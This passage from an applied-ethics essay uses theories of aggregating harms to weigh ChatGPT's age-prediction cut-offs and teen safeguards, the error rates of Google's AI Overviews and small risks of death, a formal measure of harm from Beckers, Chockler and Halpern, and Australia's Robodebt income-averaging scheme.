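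Much less is known about the adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who feared for their privacy if they had to prove their age. OpenAI concedes that its prediction "is not perfect" but has not published how often it wrongly flags adults. The only error rate in circulation is for minors taken for adults, which was about 12% at times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal. At that rate, the system would take about 12 million of its some 100 million weekly users under 18 for adults.

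### Where to set the cut-off

A prediction model of this kind typically gives each account a score for how likely its owner is to be a minor, and the company chooses the score above which the restrictions apply. With any given model, a lower cut-off catches more minors but misclassifies more adults. A better model would miss fewer minors and misclassify fewer adults, though it might need more data about everyone.

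Suppose that 100 million minors and 700 million adults use a chatbot each week, and that its age-prediction model gives scores from 0 to 100. At a cut-off of 70, the model catches 80 million minors and wrongly flags 7 million adults. At 60, it catches 88 million minors and wrongly flags 12 million adults. The 100 million minors and the 12 million missed at 60 match reported figures for ChatGPT, and the total of 800 million is close to its weekly users in October 2025. The other numbers are invented. Lowering the cut-off therefore burdens five million more adults and protects eight million more minors. Suppose also that one of those eight million would otherwise have died.

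On the four-step ladder, each adult's nuisance has a strength of 1 and the death has a strength of 1,000,000. A full aggregator adds the nuisances up to 5,000,000, equal to five deaths, so she leaves the cut-off at 70. She would lower it if that saved six lives. A limited aggregator lowers the cut-off because each nuisance is only a millionth as strong as the claim against death, far below the relevance threshold of one hundredth. An opponent of aggregation also lowers it, because the teenager's claim is the strongest.

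The full aggregator's verdict depends heavily on how bad the nuisance is. If each wrongly flagged adult loses two minutes, five million adults lose about 19 years in total, while a teenager who dies loses perhaps 60. Measured in lost time alone, the nuisances don't outweigh the death, and the full aggregator should lower the cut-off as well. To reach a strength of 1 on this measure, the nuisance would have to take about half an hour from each adult. Someone who never proves her age and gets a few unhelpful answers every week for a year could easily lose that much.

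The limited aggregator has the opposite difficulty. If lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 saves another life and takes two minutes from each of tens of millions of adults, he has to lower it again. He must keep lowering it until the company checks every adult's age or someone stands to lose something serious.

### Does the restricted version save anyone?

All three views assume in this case that the restrictions prevent a death, and the evidence for that is poor. Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. The Indian Express's *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reported the results in October 2026. In one test, researchers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults and repeatedly signalled that the user was a teenager,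 sometimes by giving an age of 13. The chatbot acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. A week may have been too short for a fair test, since the prediction model relies partly on an account's history, but a parent would expect the protections to apply to a child who says she is 13.

Researchers also linked more than a dozen teenage accounts to parents' accounts and held conversations that became explicit about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent's account received an alert within the test's one-hour limit. On prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that mentioned a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

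Better or worse replies on a test do not prove that a product saves lives or causes deaths. But if moving a teenager to the restricted version does her no good, she has no claim to weigh against the adults' claims. On all three views, the company should then leave the adults alone and repair the safeguard.

### Changing what people stand to lose

Suppose that the only way to prove one's age is to hand over a passport, and that this is a moderate harm because documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at one of its contractors might have exposed ID photos that it had collected from about 70,000 users for age appeals. With a strength of 100 each, the claims of five million adults add up to 500 deaths for the full aggregator. The limited aggregator still ignores them, since 100 is only a ten-thousandth of 1,000,000. If his threshold were one ten-thousandth,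 they would all count and he would reverse his verdict.

It matters, however, that ChatGPT's users can refuse to verify their age. An adult wrongly judged to be a minor can stay in the restricted version if she hates the idea of sending her passport to a stranger, so the error leaves her with whichever option she minds less. That is a nuisance for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners, but a crime novelist might find both options a serious burden.

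The verdicts change again if the safeguard prevents distress instead of death. Suppose the restrictions spare one teenager a few weeks of misery over her looks, a moderate harm. Each adult's nuisance is now exactly one hundredth as strong as the strongest competing claim, so it counts, and 101 nuisances outweigh her distress. The limited aggregator now agrees with the full aggregator that sparing one such teenager can't justify flagging five million adults. If the restrictions spared 80,000 teenagers the same misery, about one in a hundred of the eight million whom the lower cut-off protects, both would lower the cut-off, because that misery equals 8,000,000 nuisances, more than the adults' 5,000,000. The opponent of aggregation would lower it for a single unhappy teenager, which seems the least attractive of the three positions here.

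In the most troubling variation, an adult in crisis who relies on frank late-night conversations with ChatGPT finds one evening that it treats her as a child. The Common Sense Media results make it more plausible that the restricted version would serve her worse. If one of the five million adults dies as a result, one person dies under either setting of the cut-off. A full aggregator lets the other adults' nuisances break the tie and leaves the cut-off at 70. For the limited aggregator, the nuisances stay irrelevant, like the sore throat in Kamm's example, and he has no reason to prefer either setting. If two adults die, he should leave the cut-off at 70. An opponent of aggregation sees equally strong claims on both sides, however many adults die.

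| What the lower cut-off prevents | What it costs five million adults | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation | No aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | A nuisance each | Leave it at 70 | Lower it | Lower it |
| One death | A moderate harm each | Leave it at 70 | Lower it | Lower it |
| One teenager's moderate distress | A nuisance each | Leave it at 70 | Leave it at 70 | Lower it |
| One death | A nuisance each, and one adult's death | Leave it at 70 | Tie | Tie |

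The adults' losses in the last row differ greatly in size, a complication that is developed further in the Robodebt case. The company could avoid some of this conflict by giving adults and teenagers the same careful response to signs of suicide and using the age check only for things like erotica. A wrongly flagged adult would then lose no help in a crisis, and a teenager the model mistook for an adult would still have some protection.

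### Norcross and the speed limit

A limited aggregator who keeps lowering the cut-off faces an objection from the utilitarian philosopher Alastair Norcross. In "Comparing Harms" (1997), he points out that a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives every year. Most people don't think it's wrong to have no such limit, although the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. So most people already accept that enough convenience can outweigh some deaths, and they have no good reason to be shocked when a utilitarian applies the same reasoning to headaches.

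Fried generalises the point in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011). She criticises contractualism, the family of theories that includes Scanlon's. Nearly all ordinary activity imposes some risk of serious harm on somebody. Fried argues that the contractualists' alternatives to aggregation work only in unusual cases at the margins of social life, and that applying them to everyday conduct would "rule out all action". Any workable rule has to let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

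A defender of limited aggregation can answer that faster roads bring more than convenience. They get patients to hospital sooner and let people live further from their jobs, and some of those people have claims strong enough to count against a death. This answer is reasonable for roads but helps much less with age checks, because almost all of the five million adults lose only a little time, or some answers they would have liked.

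Another answer is that drivers share the risk as well as the benefit. A driver who gets home ten minutes earlier also accepts a tiny chance of dying on the way, and that risk may be worth taking. The argument relies on each person's chances before anyone knows who will be killed. It fails for age checks, because adults get the convenience of having no checks while teenagers run the risk. Wrong answers in AI search will be a better test of it. A road outside a school is a closer comparison to age checks, and many towns set a much lower speed limit there. Norcross could reply that the limit there is usually 20 miles an hour, although 5 would be safer.

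The remaining answer is to admit that speed limits are too high. That is consistent, and it resembles Voorhoeve's willingness to condemn spending on minor ailments from a fixed health budget. But the argument for lower limits doesn't stop at 50 miles an hour, just as the argument about the cut-off doesn't stop at 60. Limited aggregation stops requiring restrictions only when they would seriously harm somebody. People without identity papers, for instance, might lose a service they depend on. The objection succeeds on this point, because anyone who believes that no amount of convenience outweighs a life has to accept far more checks than most of us would tolerate.

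Norcross's argument supports OpenAI less than it might appear to, because a government that sets a speed limit fails to prevent deaths that drivers cause, whereas the lawsuits accuse OpenAI of contributing to deaths through its own product. Even a full aggregator can therefore judge OpenAI more harshly than the government.

### From a nuisance to a death in small steps

Norcross's other argument starts from the claim that one death is less bad than some large number of slightly smaller harms, perhaps the loss of both legs. Those together are less bad than some larger number of still slightly smaller harms, and so on down to mild headaches. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

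The ladder has three steps. Each harm is one hundredth as strong as the one above it, which is strong enough to pass the relevance test. A limited aggregator therefore agrees that 101 serious harms, such as lasting eating disorders, outweigh one death. He agrees that 10,101 moderate harms outweigh the 101 eating disorders, since they add up to 1,010,100 against 1,010,000 if a minor nuisance counts as 1. He also agrees that 1,010,101 minor nuisances outweigh the 10,101 moderate harms. Yet when he compares the nuisances directly with the death, he says that the death matters more.

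Temkin is prepared to consider that "worse than" isn't transitive, which is a lot to give up. Most defenders instead confine their view to what we ought to choose. Tomlin, who finds the published replies convincing, argues that even a utilitarian should expect such choices to run in a circle sometimes. Suppose a utilitarian must give a good to one of three candidates, A, B or C. Other people would be happiest if A got it, less happy if B did, and least happy if C did. But C would be so miserable about losing to A in particular that, when only those two are candidates, C should get it. The utilitarian should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

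The utilitarian may object that "A wins and C is miserable" is a different option from "A wins against B". A limited aggregator can say the same about age checks. Sparing adults a nuisance when a teenager's life is at stake is a different choice from sparing them a nuisance when the alternative is preventing moderate distress. Voorhoeve replies along these lines, and the reply shows that limited aggregation is not contradictory.

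A practical danger remains. Suppose a safety team can run only one project at a time and reconsiders its choice every three months. It first drops a safeguard that would prevent one death in favour of one that prevents 101 eating disorders. It then switches to sparing 10,101 users a wrongful ban of several weeks, and finally to sparing 1,010,101 adults an age check. A limited aggregator could defend each switch, but by the end of the year the team has given up a life to spare adults an age check, which he would never have allowed in a single decision. The team could prevent this by comparing each new project with everything it has already given up. It would then need a rule for choosing among three or more options at once, and the need for such a rule is what makes the case of sexual deepfakes difficult.

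### What people say when asked

Much of the appeal of limited aggregation comes from the claim that most people already believe it. Voorhoeve's own survey could not settle whether they do, because most respondents came from philosophy. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) put similar questions to an online sample chosen to resemble the British population.

Respondents read about a nail disease that causes minor discomfort, paraplegia, and an autoimmune disorder that is soon fatal without treatment. They first rated how hard each condition is to live with, from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded 53 people who did not rank the conditions in the intended order, leaving 389. Each respondent then chose between two programmes that would each cure 100 people, one of the fatal disorder and the other of a lesser condition. Those who chose to cure the fatal disorder had to say how many people the other programme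 would have to cure for the two to be equally worth funding, or that no number would be enough.

When the lesser condition was the nail disease, 71% answered that no number would be enough, compared with 13% when it was paraplegia. Based on both answers, 33% of respondents fitted limited aggregation and 12% fitted full aggregation. Another 12% always put the dying first, whatever the numbers. The remaining 44% fitted none of these positions, mostly because they gave equal priority to programmes that cured the same number of people, even though the conditions differed in severity. About 20% gave paraplegia and the fatal disorder equal priority although they had rated the fatal disorder as substantially worse. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that a view like Taurek's, which lets a helper favour either group, might explain this. Some of these people may have disliked having to choose.

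A stricter count treats every such equal answer as a refusal to rank by severity, which reduces the share for limited aggregation to 25% and the share for full aggregation to 10%. The researchers also told some respondents that the health system already covered the fatal disorder, and others that it covered only the milder conditions, but found no robust effect on the answers.

Earlier studies found similar results with weaker designs. In one reviewed by Luptakova and Voorhoeve, Ubel and colleagues (1996) asked 42 university students how many cures of a lesser condition would bring the same benefit as saving ten lives. When the condition was a small cyst on the hand, 40.5% said no number would be enough, compared with 4.8% when it was a brain tumour that caused debilitating headaches. But the question was about total benefit, and a person can believe that curing enough cysts does more good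 and still think it wrong to let ten people die. Damschroder and colleagues (2007) asked 827 Americans to choose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing up to a million of something less severe. The share who always chose the people with quadriplegia was 40% when the alternative was curing paralysis of one foot and 7% when it was curing paraplegia. A paralysed foot is still a substantial harm, so this study probably missed people who would always choose the ten only over curing a milder condition.

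These results count against the claim that full aggregation is common sense, though they don't show majority support for limited aggregation either. Full aggregators can also question the answers. People have little feeling for the difference between a million and a billion, so respondents may have answered "no number" only because very large numbers all feel alike. The British respondents took about six minutes over the whole questionnaire, which left little time to consider how many nail complaints equal a life.

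An age check is presumably milder than the nail disease, which suggests that most people would not let five million age checks outweigh a death. But Luptakova and Voorhoeve told respondents to assume that the treatment would be a full cure. People who knew how often ChatGPT's safeguards had failed tests might reasonably ask how many deaths the age check prevents before accepting the nuisance.

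## Wrong answers in AI search: small errors with a small chance of grave harm

Google now shows a summary written by a language model, called an AI Overview, above the links for many searches. The people who save time by reading these summaries are also the ones who suffer when a summary is wrong, and nobody knows in advance which of them will suffer badly. This makes AI search more like a fast road, where the drivers who get home sooner are also the ones who may crash, than like lax age checks, which spare adults a nuisance but leave teenagers with the risk.

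### How often the summaries are wrong

The most widely reported measurement comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested AI Overviews for the New York Times. Its software entered questions into Google Search and saved each summary and the passages it cited. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI compiled. One language model judged whether each summary answered the question correctly, and another judged whether the cited passages supported the summary's claims. People at Oumi then checked a small sample of these judgments by hand.

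The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the results of 4,326 searches. Google's summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Only 39% of the later summaries were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited, so users often had no easy way to check the answers.

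Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi answers that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version differ by no more than about three points. That addresses the mistakes but not the choice of questions. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening, so ordinary searches probably produce fewer errors. Oumi also didn't test whether people would have found better answers by reading the links, or measure how often chatbots are wrong.

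Google handles about five trillion searches a year, so even a low error rate means a great many errors. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, applies a 9% error rate and estimates 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 600 million a day. This assumes that about half of all searches show a summary. TechSpot's estimate is more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, or nearly 1.4 billion a day, which assumes that every search shows one. If ordinary searches go wrong only a tenth as often as SimpleQA questions, there are still between 60 million and 140 million wrong answers a day.

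Most of these errors probably do readers little harm. One summary gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. Errors in health advice are more worrying. The Guardian reported that misleading advice in the summaries puts people at risk, and FeedBagel's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale* lists an Ars Technica story reporting that Google removed some health summaries after an investigation found dangerous flaws. Oumi counted wrong answers but did not follow the people who read them, so its study does not estimate how often a wrong answer kills or badly injures someone.

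### A billion tiny risks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a billion people each get one wrong answer, and that each answer independently has a one in ten million chance of killing the reader. That risk is small, about the same as the risk of a fatal injury on one car trip in the United States, which *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) puts at roughly one in ten million.

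A death has a strength of 1,000,000 on the four-step ladder, so a one-in-ten-million chance of death has a strength of 0.1, a tenth of a minor claim. But a billion such chances add up to about 100 deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The company can therefore be practically certain that about 100 of its users will die, even though no individual user has much reason to worry.

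A full aggregator can treat the errors either as a billion small risks or as a hundred deaths, because the total strength is 100,000,000 in both cases. A limited aggregator has to choose between these descriptions, because Voorhoeve's test compares the strengths of individual claims. He worked out the test for choices in which we know what will happen to each person.

On the *ex ante* view, which the philosopher Johann Frick defends, a person's claim is her loss multiplied by its probability, measured before anyone knows who will be unlucky. The users then have a billion claims of 0.1, and nobody has a strong one. On the *ex post* view, we look at the harms people will actually suffer. If we can be certain that somebody will die, we treat the choice as though we already knew who. Francis attributes versions of this view to Scanlon, Sophia Reibetanz and Michael Otsuka. Reibetanz suggests departing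 from the ex ante view only when we *know* that someone will suffer the harm. Read strictly, her rule would not apply to the search users, because the chance that nobody dies, e⁻¹⁰⁰, is not zero. Francis finds it implausible that the difference between certainty and near-certainty could matter so much.

### One named man against a hundred unnamed users

Suppose the same company also makes insulin pump software with a fault that will kill one particular man next week. Its one team of engineers can either fix the fault or prevent the billion wrong answers. On the ex ante view, the man's claim has a strength of 1,000,000 and each user's claim a strength of 0.1. The relevance threshold is one hundredth of the man's claim, so the users' claims don't count. The engineers should therefore fix the pump, and about a hundred users die. On the ex post view, the choice is between one death and about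 a hundred, so the engineers should protect the users.

Francis thinks the ex ante verdict is plainly wrong. In his example, we can save either a Californian called Ted or 800 people whom a lottery will pick at random from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying, so on the ex ante view we save Ted. In a more extreme version, we can either save Ted's left hand or stop a lottery that will kill a trillion out of a quintillion aliens who matter morally as much as humans. Each alien's risk is one in a million, which presumably doesn't count against the certain loss of a hand, so on the ex ante view we should apparently save the hand.

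A limited aggregator can't avoid this problem by lowering the threshold. To make the search users' claims relevant to the man's, he would have to count claims one ten-millionth as strong as a death. A wasted trip, with a strength of 1, would then also count against a death, and little would separate him from a full aggregator.

Frick accepts that the ex ante view covers only part of morality. He holds that we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and that these can justify saving the larger number of unnamed people. But Francis, taking the objection from Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, points out that if we simply add up those reasons, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. Frick therefore needs a rule that adds up statistical deaths against a named man's death but doesn't add up headaches. Francis argues that such a rule would already be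 the theory we were looking for, so we would no longer need the ex ante view.

There is still something to be said for the ex ante verdict. Voorhoeve's sympathy test is whether a person may put her own claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one. It would be hard to justify refusing a one-in-ten-million risk of death if a stranger would certainly die as a result, since most people take a risk of that size whenever they drive to a shop. The test therefore seems to make each user's claim irrelevant. Francis uses a slightly different test, which is whether appealing to the competing claim would be disrespectful to the man. He thinks it would be disrespectful to appeal to a headache, but not to a risk of death, however small.

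I think the sympathy test goes wrong here because it covers only what each user individually owes the man, so the hundred deaths are left out of every comparison. Lazar denies that we should look only at one person at a time. He thinks you can sometimes have a duty to give up saving both your legs if that saves one leg each for enough other people. If duties of rescue can depend on a group, relevance may too.

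Opponents of aggregation also disagree about risk. Those who apply the ex ante view would save the man, because his individual claim is by far the strongest. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, rejects that view and compares the *expected strongest complaint* against each option. For the search users, this is the loss of a life multiplied by the near-certainty that at least one of them will die. Their expected strongest complaint is almost exactly as strong as the man's, and it would be no stronger if a million users were going to die.

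### A vaccine that kills a few children

A case that Francis takes from Frick is a problem for the ex post view. Suppose we can vaccinate 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, and the vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. We should expect about 100 children to die, and the chance that none does is again about e⁻¹⁰⁰. If the disease is bad enough, the vaccine is in every child's interest beforehand. On the ex ante view, no child has a claim against it, so we should vaccinate them all. On the ex post view, the near-certain deaths of some children seem to rule the vaccine out.

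For a limited aggregator, this depends on the threshold. Suppose that every unvaccinated child would catch the disease. If it would harm each child moderately, each claim has a strength of 100 and is irrelevant to a death, so on the ex post view he must withhold the vaccine. If it would cause serious harm, such as lasting disability, each claim has a strength of 10,000 and counts. The 100 million claims then far outweigh the hundred deaths, and he vaccinates. So the objection is strongest against people who reject aggregation altogether, since on the ex post view they must withhold the vaccine in both cases.

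Francis mentions two replies. The first is that the vaccine turned out to be bad for the children who died, and perhaps what actually happened to them matters more than what was in their interest before anyone knew. The second, which Alec Walen has suggested, is that we might suppose anyone who stands to gain from the whole package would give up her claim against its risks.

AI search would be like the vaccine if the summaries gave each of the billion users a convenience with a strength of 1 and one wrong answer that carried a risk with a strength of 0.1. Each user could then expect to gain, so on the ex ante view the company may keep the summaries. On the ex post view, a limited aggregator has to withdraw them, because a billion conveniences don't count against a hundred deaths.

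| Choice | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation, ex ante | Limited aggregation, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one named man or about 100 unnamed users | Protect the users | Save the man | Protect the users |
| Vaccinate against a moderate disease, with about 100 deaths | Vaccinate | Vaccinate | Don't vaccinate |
| Vaccinate against a serious disease, with about 100 deaths | Vaccinate | Vaccinate | Vaccinate |
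| Keep convenient summaries, with about 100 deaths | Keep them | Keep them | Withdraw them |

Walen's reply is weaker for AI search than for the vaccine, because a parent can ask a doctor how dangerous a vaccine is. Google prints a notice under each summary that AI responses may include mistakes, but a user who reads it doesn't learn how large the risk is, and she can hardly give up a claim she doesn't know she has. The comparison also assumes that people would be safe without the summaries. If the ordinary links misled just as many people, about a hundred would die with or without the summaries.

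### Whose claim is the strong one?

Francis has another objection to the ex post view. He imagines a lottery with 100 million tickets in which the holder of the winning ticket dies. We can stop it, but then 99 million other people will each break a finger. In one version, 99 million people hold one ticket each, so there is a 99% chance that somebody dies. On the ex post view we have to stop the lottery, just as we would if one person held all 99 million tickets. In another version, the only player is Bill, who holds one ticket. Here we may obviously let the lottery run to prevent the broken fingers, because Bill's risk is smaller than the risk of one car trip.

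Bill's risk is the same in both versions, and so is every other player's. If his claim becomes strong because other people have joined the lottery, its strength no longer depends on what he himself stands to lose. But limited aggregation was supposed to differ from full aggregation by comparing people one at a time. Otsuka answers that a real person will die, even though nobody can name her yet, and that we should give her a strong claim now. Francis replies that if that person is Bill, and he has a strong claim because his number will come up, he must also have one when he plays alone. We could then never drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, since some pedestrian might have a strong claim of the same kind.

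Francis's own proposal is a compromise. A claim's weight in the total, and its power to make other claims irrelevant, depend on the loss multiplied by its probability. Whether the claim stays relevant depends on how bad the loss would be if it happened. Each search user therefore adds only 0.1 to the total, but her claim still counts against that of the man with the faulty pump because she might die. The users' claims add up to 100,000,000 against his 1,000,000, so the engineers should protect the users. The proposal also permits vaccinating the children, since no child has an expected loss from it. It applies in the same way when one event would kill everyone or no one, a kind of risk that matters most for AI-assisted weapons.

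The drawback is that nobody in a large group has a claim strong enough to make trivial harms irrelevant. Suppose we can stop one randomly chosen Californian from being killed or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. Francis has to say that we should prevent the migraines if there are enough of them. Limited aggregation was meant to avoid this kind of verdict, and Joe Horton objects to the view on this point.

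### Horton's argument from risk

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no view of this kind can be adequate. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, had already argued that we can't consistently condemn curing many headaches if one person dies as a result, while allowing a tiny risk of death to cure one headache, because anyone who keeps taking that risk will probably kill someone. Horton's version has three cases, slightly simplified here, in which "a zillion" stands for any enormous number.

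1. You can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that somebody else dies. You should snap. People take larger risks when they drive to buy aspirin for a friend.
2. You can cure a zillion headaches with one snap, but one randomly chosen person out of a zillion others will die. A limited aggregator says you must not snap.
3. You walk down a corridor past a zillion buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end, a draw decides which ticket wins, and anyone who holds it dies.

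Pressing any single button has the same effect as the snap that cures one headache, so you should press it. If you should press each button, it seems you may press them all. But then you have cured a zillion headaches and made it certain that one random person will die, which you may not do with one snap.

The verdict about the single headache is hard to deny, because denying it would rule out even a small errand for a friend. The ex ante view and Francis's compromise both avoid the contradiction by allowing the snap that cures a zillion headaches. Horton finds it bizarre to allow this while letting any number of people keep their headaches to save one named person. Francis replies that a named person can complain that we left her to certain death, whereas nobody in the random group faced more than a tiny risk.

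Francis supports this with an estimate that, if air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making in-flight entertainment systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. It is far from obvious that we should stop making them. If making them instead leaked a chemical certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would look much stronger. He claims only that people's intuitions differ between the two cases, which is probably true. That doesn't show that they ought to differ, and a relative of someone who died from the pollution might not think they should.

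Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, defends limited aggregation without accepting the snap that cures a zillion headaches. He shows that the trouble arises even without risk. Suppose a limited aggregator would save 20 arms rather than one life, and 20 fingers rather than one arm, but one life rather than any number of fingers. On Monday the aggregator can save either 2 lives or 40 arms, on Tuesday 80 arms or 1,600 fingers, and on Wednesday 3,200 fingers or 1 life. The aggregator knows about all three choices in advance, and they affect different people. Following these rules saves 40 arms, 1,600 fingers and one life. The opposite choices would have saved exactly twice as many of each.

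Wu thinks the mistake is mixing two ways of making choices over time. We can judge each choice only by the people it affects, or choose a whole plan by its final result. Horton needs the first way to conclude that we should press each button, and the second to conclude that pressing them all is the same as one big snap. The two methods agree on ordinary choices, so we rarely notice that we are using both, but they also disagree in other cases. If someone offers you $10,000 each time you turn up an electric shock by an amount you can barely feel, it makes sense to accept every offer, yet after a thousand of them you have ten million dollars and are in excruciating pain.

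Horton objects to both methods. A limited aggregator who treats each choice separately must save the arms, then the fingers, then the one life, even though he would have to reject the same result if he could choose it all at once on Monday. If he plans ahead, what he should do on Monday depends on whether his weak heart will last until Wednesday. Wu replies that each objection appeals only to someone who already prefers the other method, so a limited aggregator should pick one method and accept its consequences.

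Planning ahead seems the better choice for a search company. Google sets up a system to answer billions of questions rather than deciding on each one, and it can estimate the number of deaths before it starts. A driver fetching aspirin makes a single trip and can reasonably judge it on its own. The drawback is that a start-up expecting to answer a thousand questions would be allowed to show summaries that Google, with the same error rate, would not. That seems less strange than the case of the man with the weak heart, because many people already expect more caution from a company whose mistakes reach more people.

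### A formal measure of harm for AI systems

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they try to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, start from AI systems that make decisions about people, and from European legislation that refers to harm without defining it closely. They compare how well a person fares with a *default* d, a level she can reasonably expect. If an action causes her to end up with utility u when an alternative would have given her u′, the harm is the smaller of d and u′, minus u, or zero if that is negative. Suppose a waiter expects a 20% tip on a $100 bill, but the customer has only $5 in cash. She does not harm him if she leaves all $5, but if she leaves $1, the harm is $4.

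When the outcome of an action is uncertain, multiplying each possible harm by its probability can lead to a conclusion most people reject. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. If death is bad enough, driving slower does less expected harm, but most people prefer the faster car even after hearing the numbers. They therefore adjust the probabilities with a *weighting function*, which in this case treats the risk as zero because that is roughly how drivers treat it.

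Beckers and colleagues use the same device to answer a puzzle from Norcross, whose speed-limit argument raised a problem for age checks. Norcross claims that one death is worse than five million headaches, that the headaches are worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that those risks are worse than one death. They reply that his examples involve different kinds of risk. People who drive out to buy headache tablets run a familiar risk and give it almost no weight, while people exposed to a poisonous gas face a frightening new one and give it too much. If we weight the two risks separately, the three rankings no longer form a circle.

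The measured harm from wrong answers then depends on the weights. If people ignore a one-in-ten-million risk because searching is so familiar, the billion errors count as no harm. If a frightening news story makes them treat the risk as twice its real size, the errors count as two hundred deaths. About a hundred people die in either case. A weighting function like this may describe how people react to risk, but a company that used one to decide whether its summaries were safe would be building its users' misjudgments into its safety standard.

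The paper deals with concentrated harm separately. It adds up the harms to individuals, then adds a fixed penalty if an action does far more harm on average to some identifiable group, which can be a single person, than to everyone else. In the faulty pump case, suppose that the default for everyone is to go on living and that the company uses the real probabilities. If it abandons the man, the total is 1,000,000 plus the penalty. If it abandons the users, the total is 100,000,000 with no penalty, because the risk falls evenly on all of them. The company should therefore save the man only if the penalty is greater than 99,000,000.

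A smaller penalty gives one person some extra protection but still lets enough unnamed victims outweigh him, a compromise many people would accept. A large enough penalty has the same effect in this case as the ex ante view. The method also requires somebody to list the groups that deserve protection before the calculation starts. That list can include the man with the pump but not the hundred users, because nobody will know who they are until they have relied on a wrong answer.

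## Robodebt: small debts and ruined lives in one programme

In the cases so far, everyone on the same side of a choice has mostly stood to lose the same thing, whether a few minutes, a tiny chance of death or a life. In most real failures, the losses vary more. Between July 2015 and November 2019, an Australian government scheme that became known as Robodebt demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients who often owed nothing. Some lost a little money and sleep, others were chased by debt collectors, and a government inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

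### How averaging produced false debts

The Department of Human Services built Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry's report, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. Unemployment and student payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax office records typically show earnings for a whole year. The scheme spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's real income in each of them. If the average was higher than the income the person had declared while on benefits, the scheme counted the difference as a sign of overpayment.

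Suppose a student works full-time for half the year, earns A$1,500 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly receives the full payment. Averaged over the year, her A$19,500 comes to A$750 a fortnight. If the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$300 in each fortnight of study and bills her for A$3,900 she does not owe.

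Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, says in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Students fared especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that recipients could challenge the figures, but that some could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Officials were supposed to exempt some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers on their files often lapsed. Private debt collectors had an incentive to mention every means of enforcement the government could use. Tribunal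 members repeatedly rejected averaging, and the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept it for almost three more years.

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. She also found that the scheme traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money", a finding Prime Minister Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, his statement on the day she delivered the report.

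Robodebt used simple rules, not machine learning, and a clerk could have made the same errors by hand, more slowly. But the kind of software makes no difference to a victim's claim. Michigan's MiDAS system, which the state's unemployment agency used from 2013 to 2015, had a similar flaw. It spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, which could lead to a fraud accusation if the weekly figures didn't match her claims. A later state review found that about 93% of the fraud findings MiDAS made without human involvement were wrong. The Dutch childcare-benefits affair did involve a learning algorithm, which scored applications for risk and took nationality into account. But much of the ruin there came from officials demanding that families repay their entire benefit over minor errors.

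### Who lost what

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission before one was set up, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them to repay almost A$752 million. That averages about A$4,000 for each person with a debt and A$2,000 for each person pursued.

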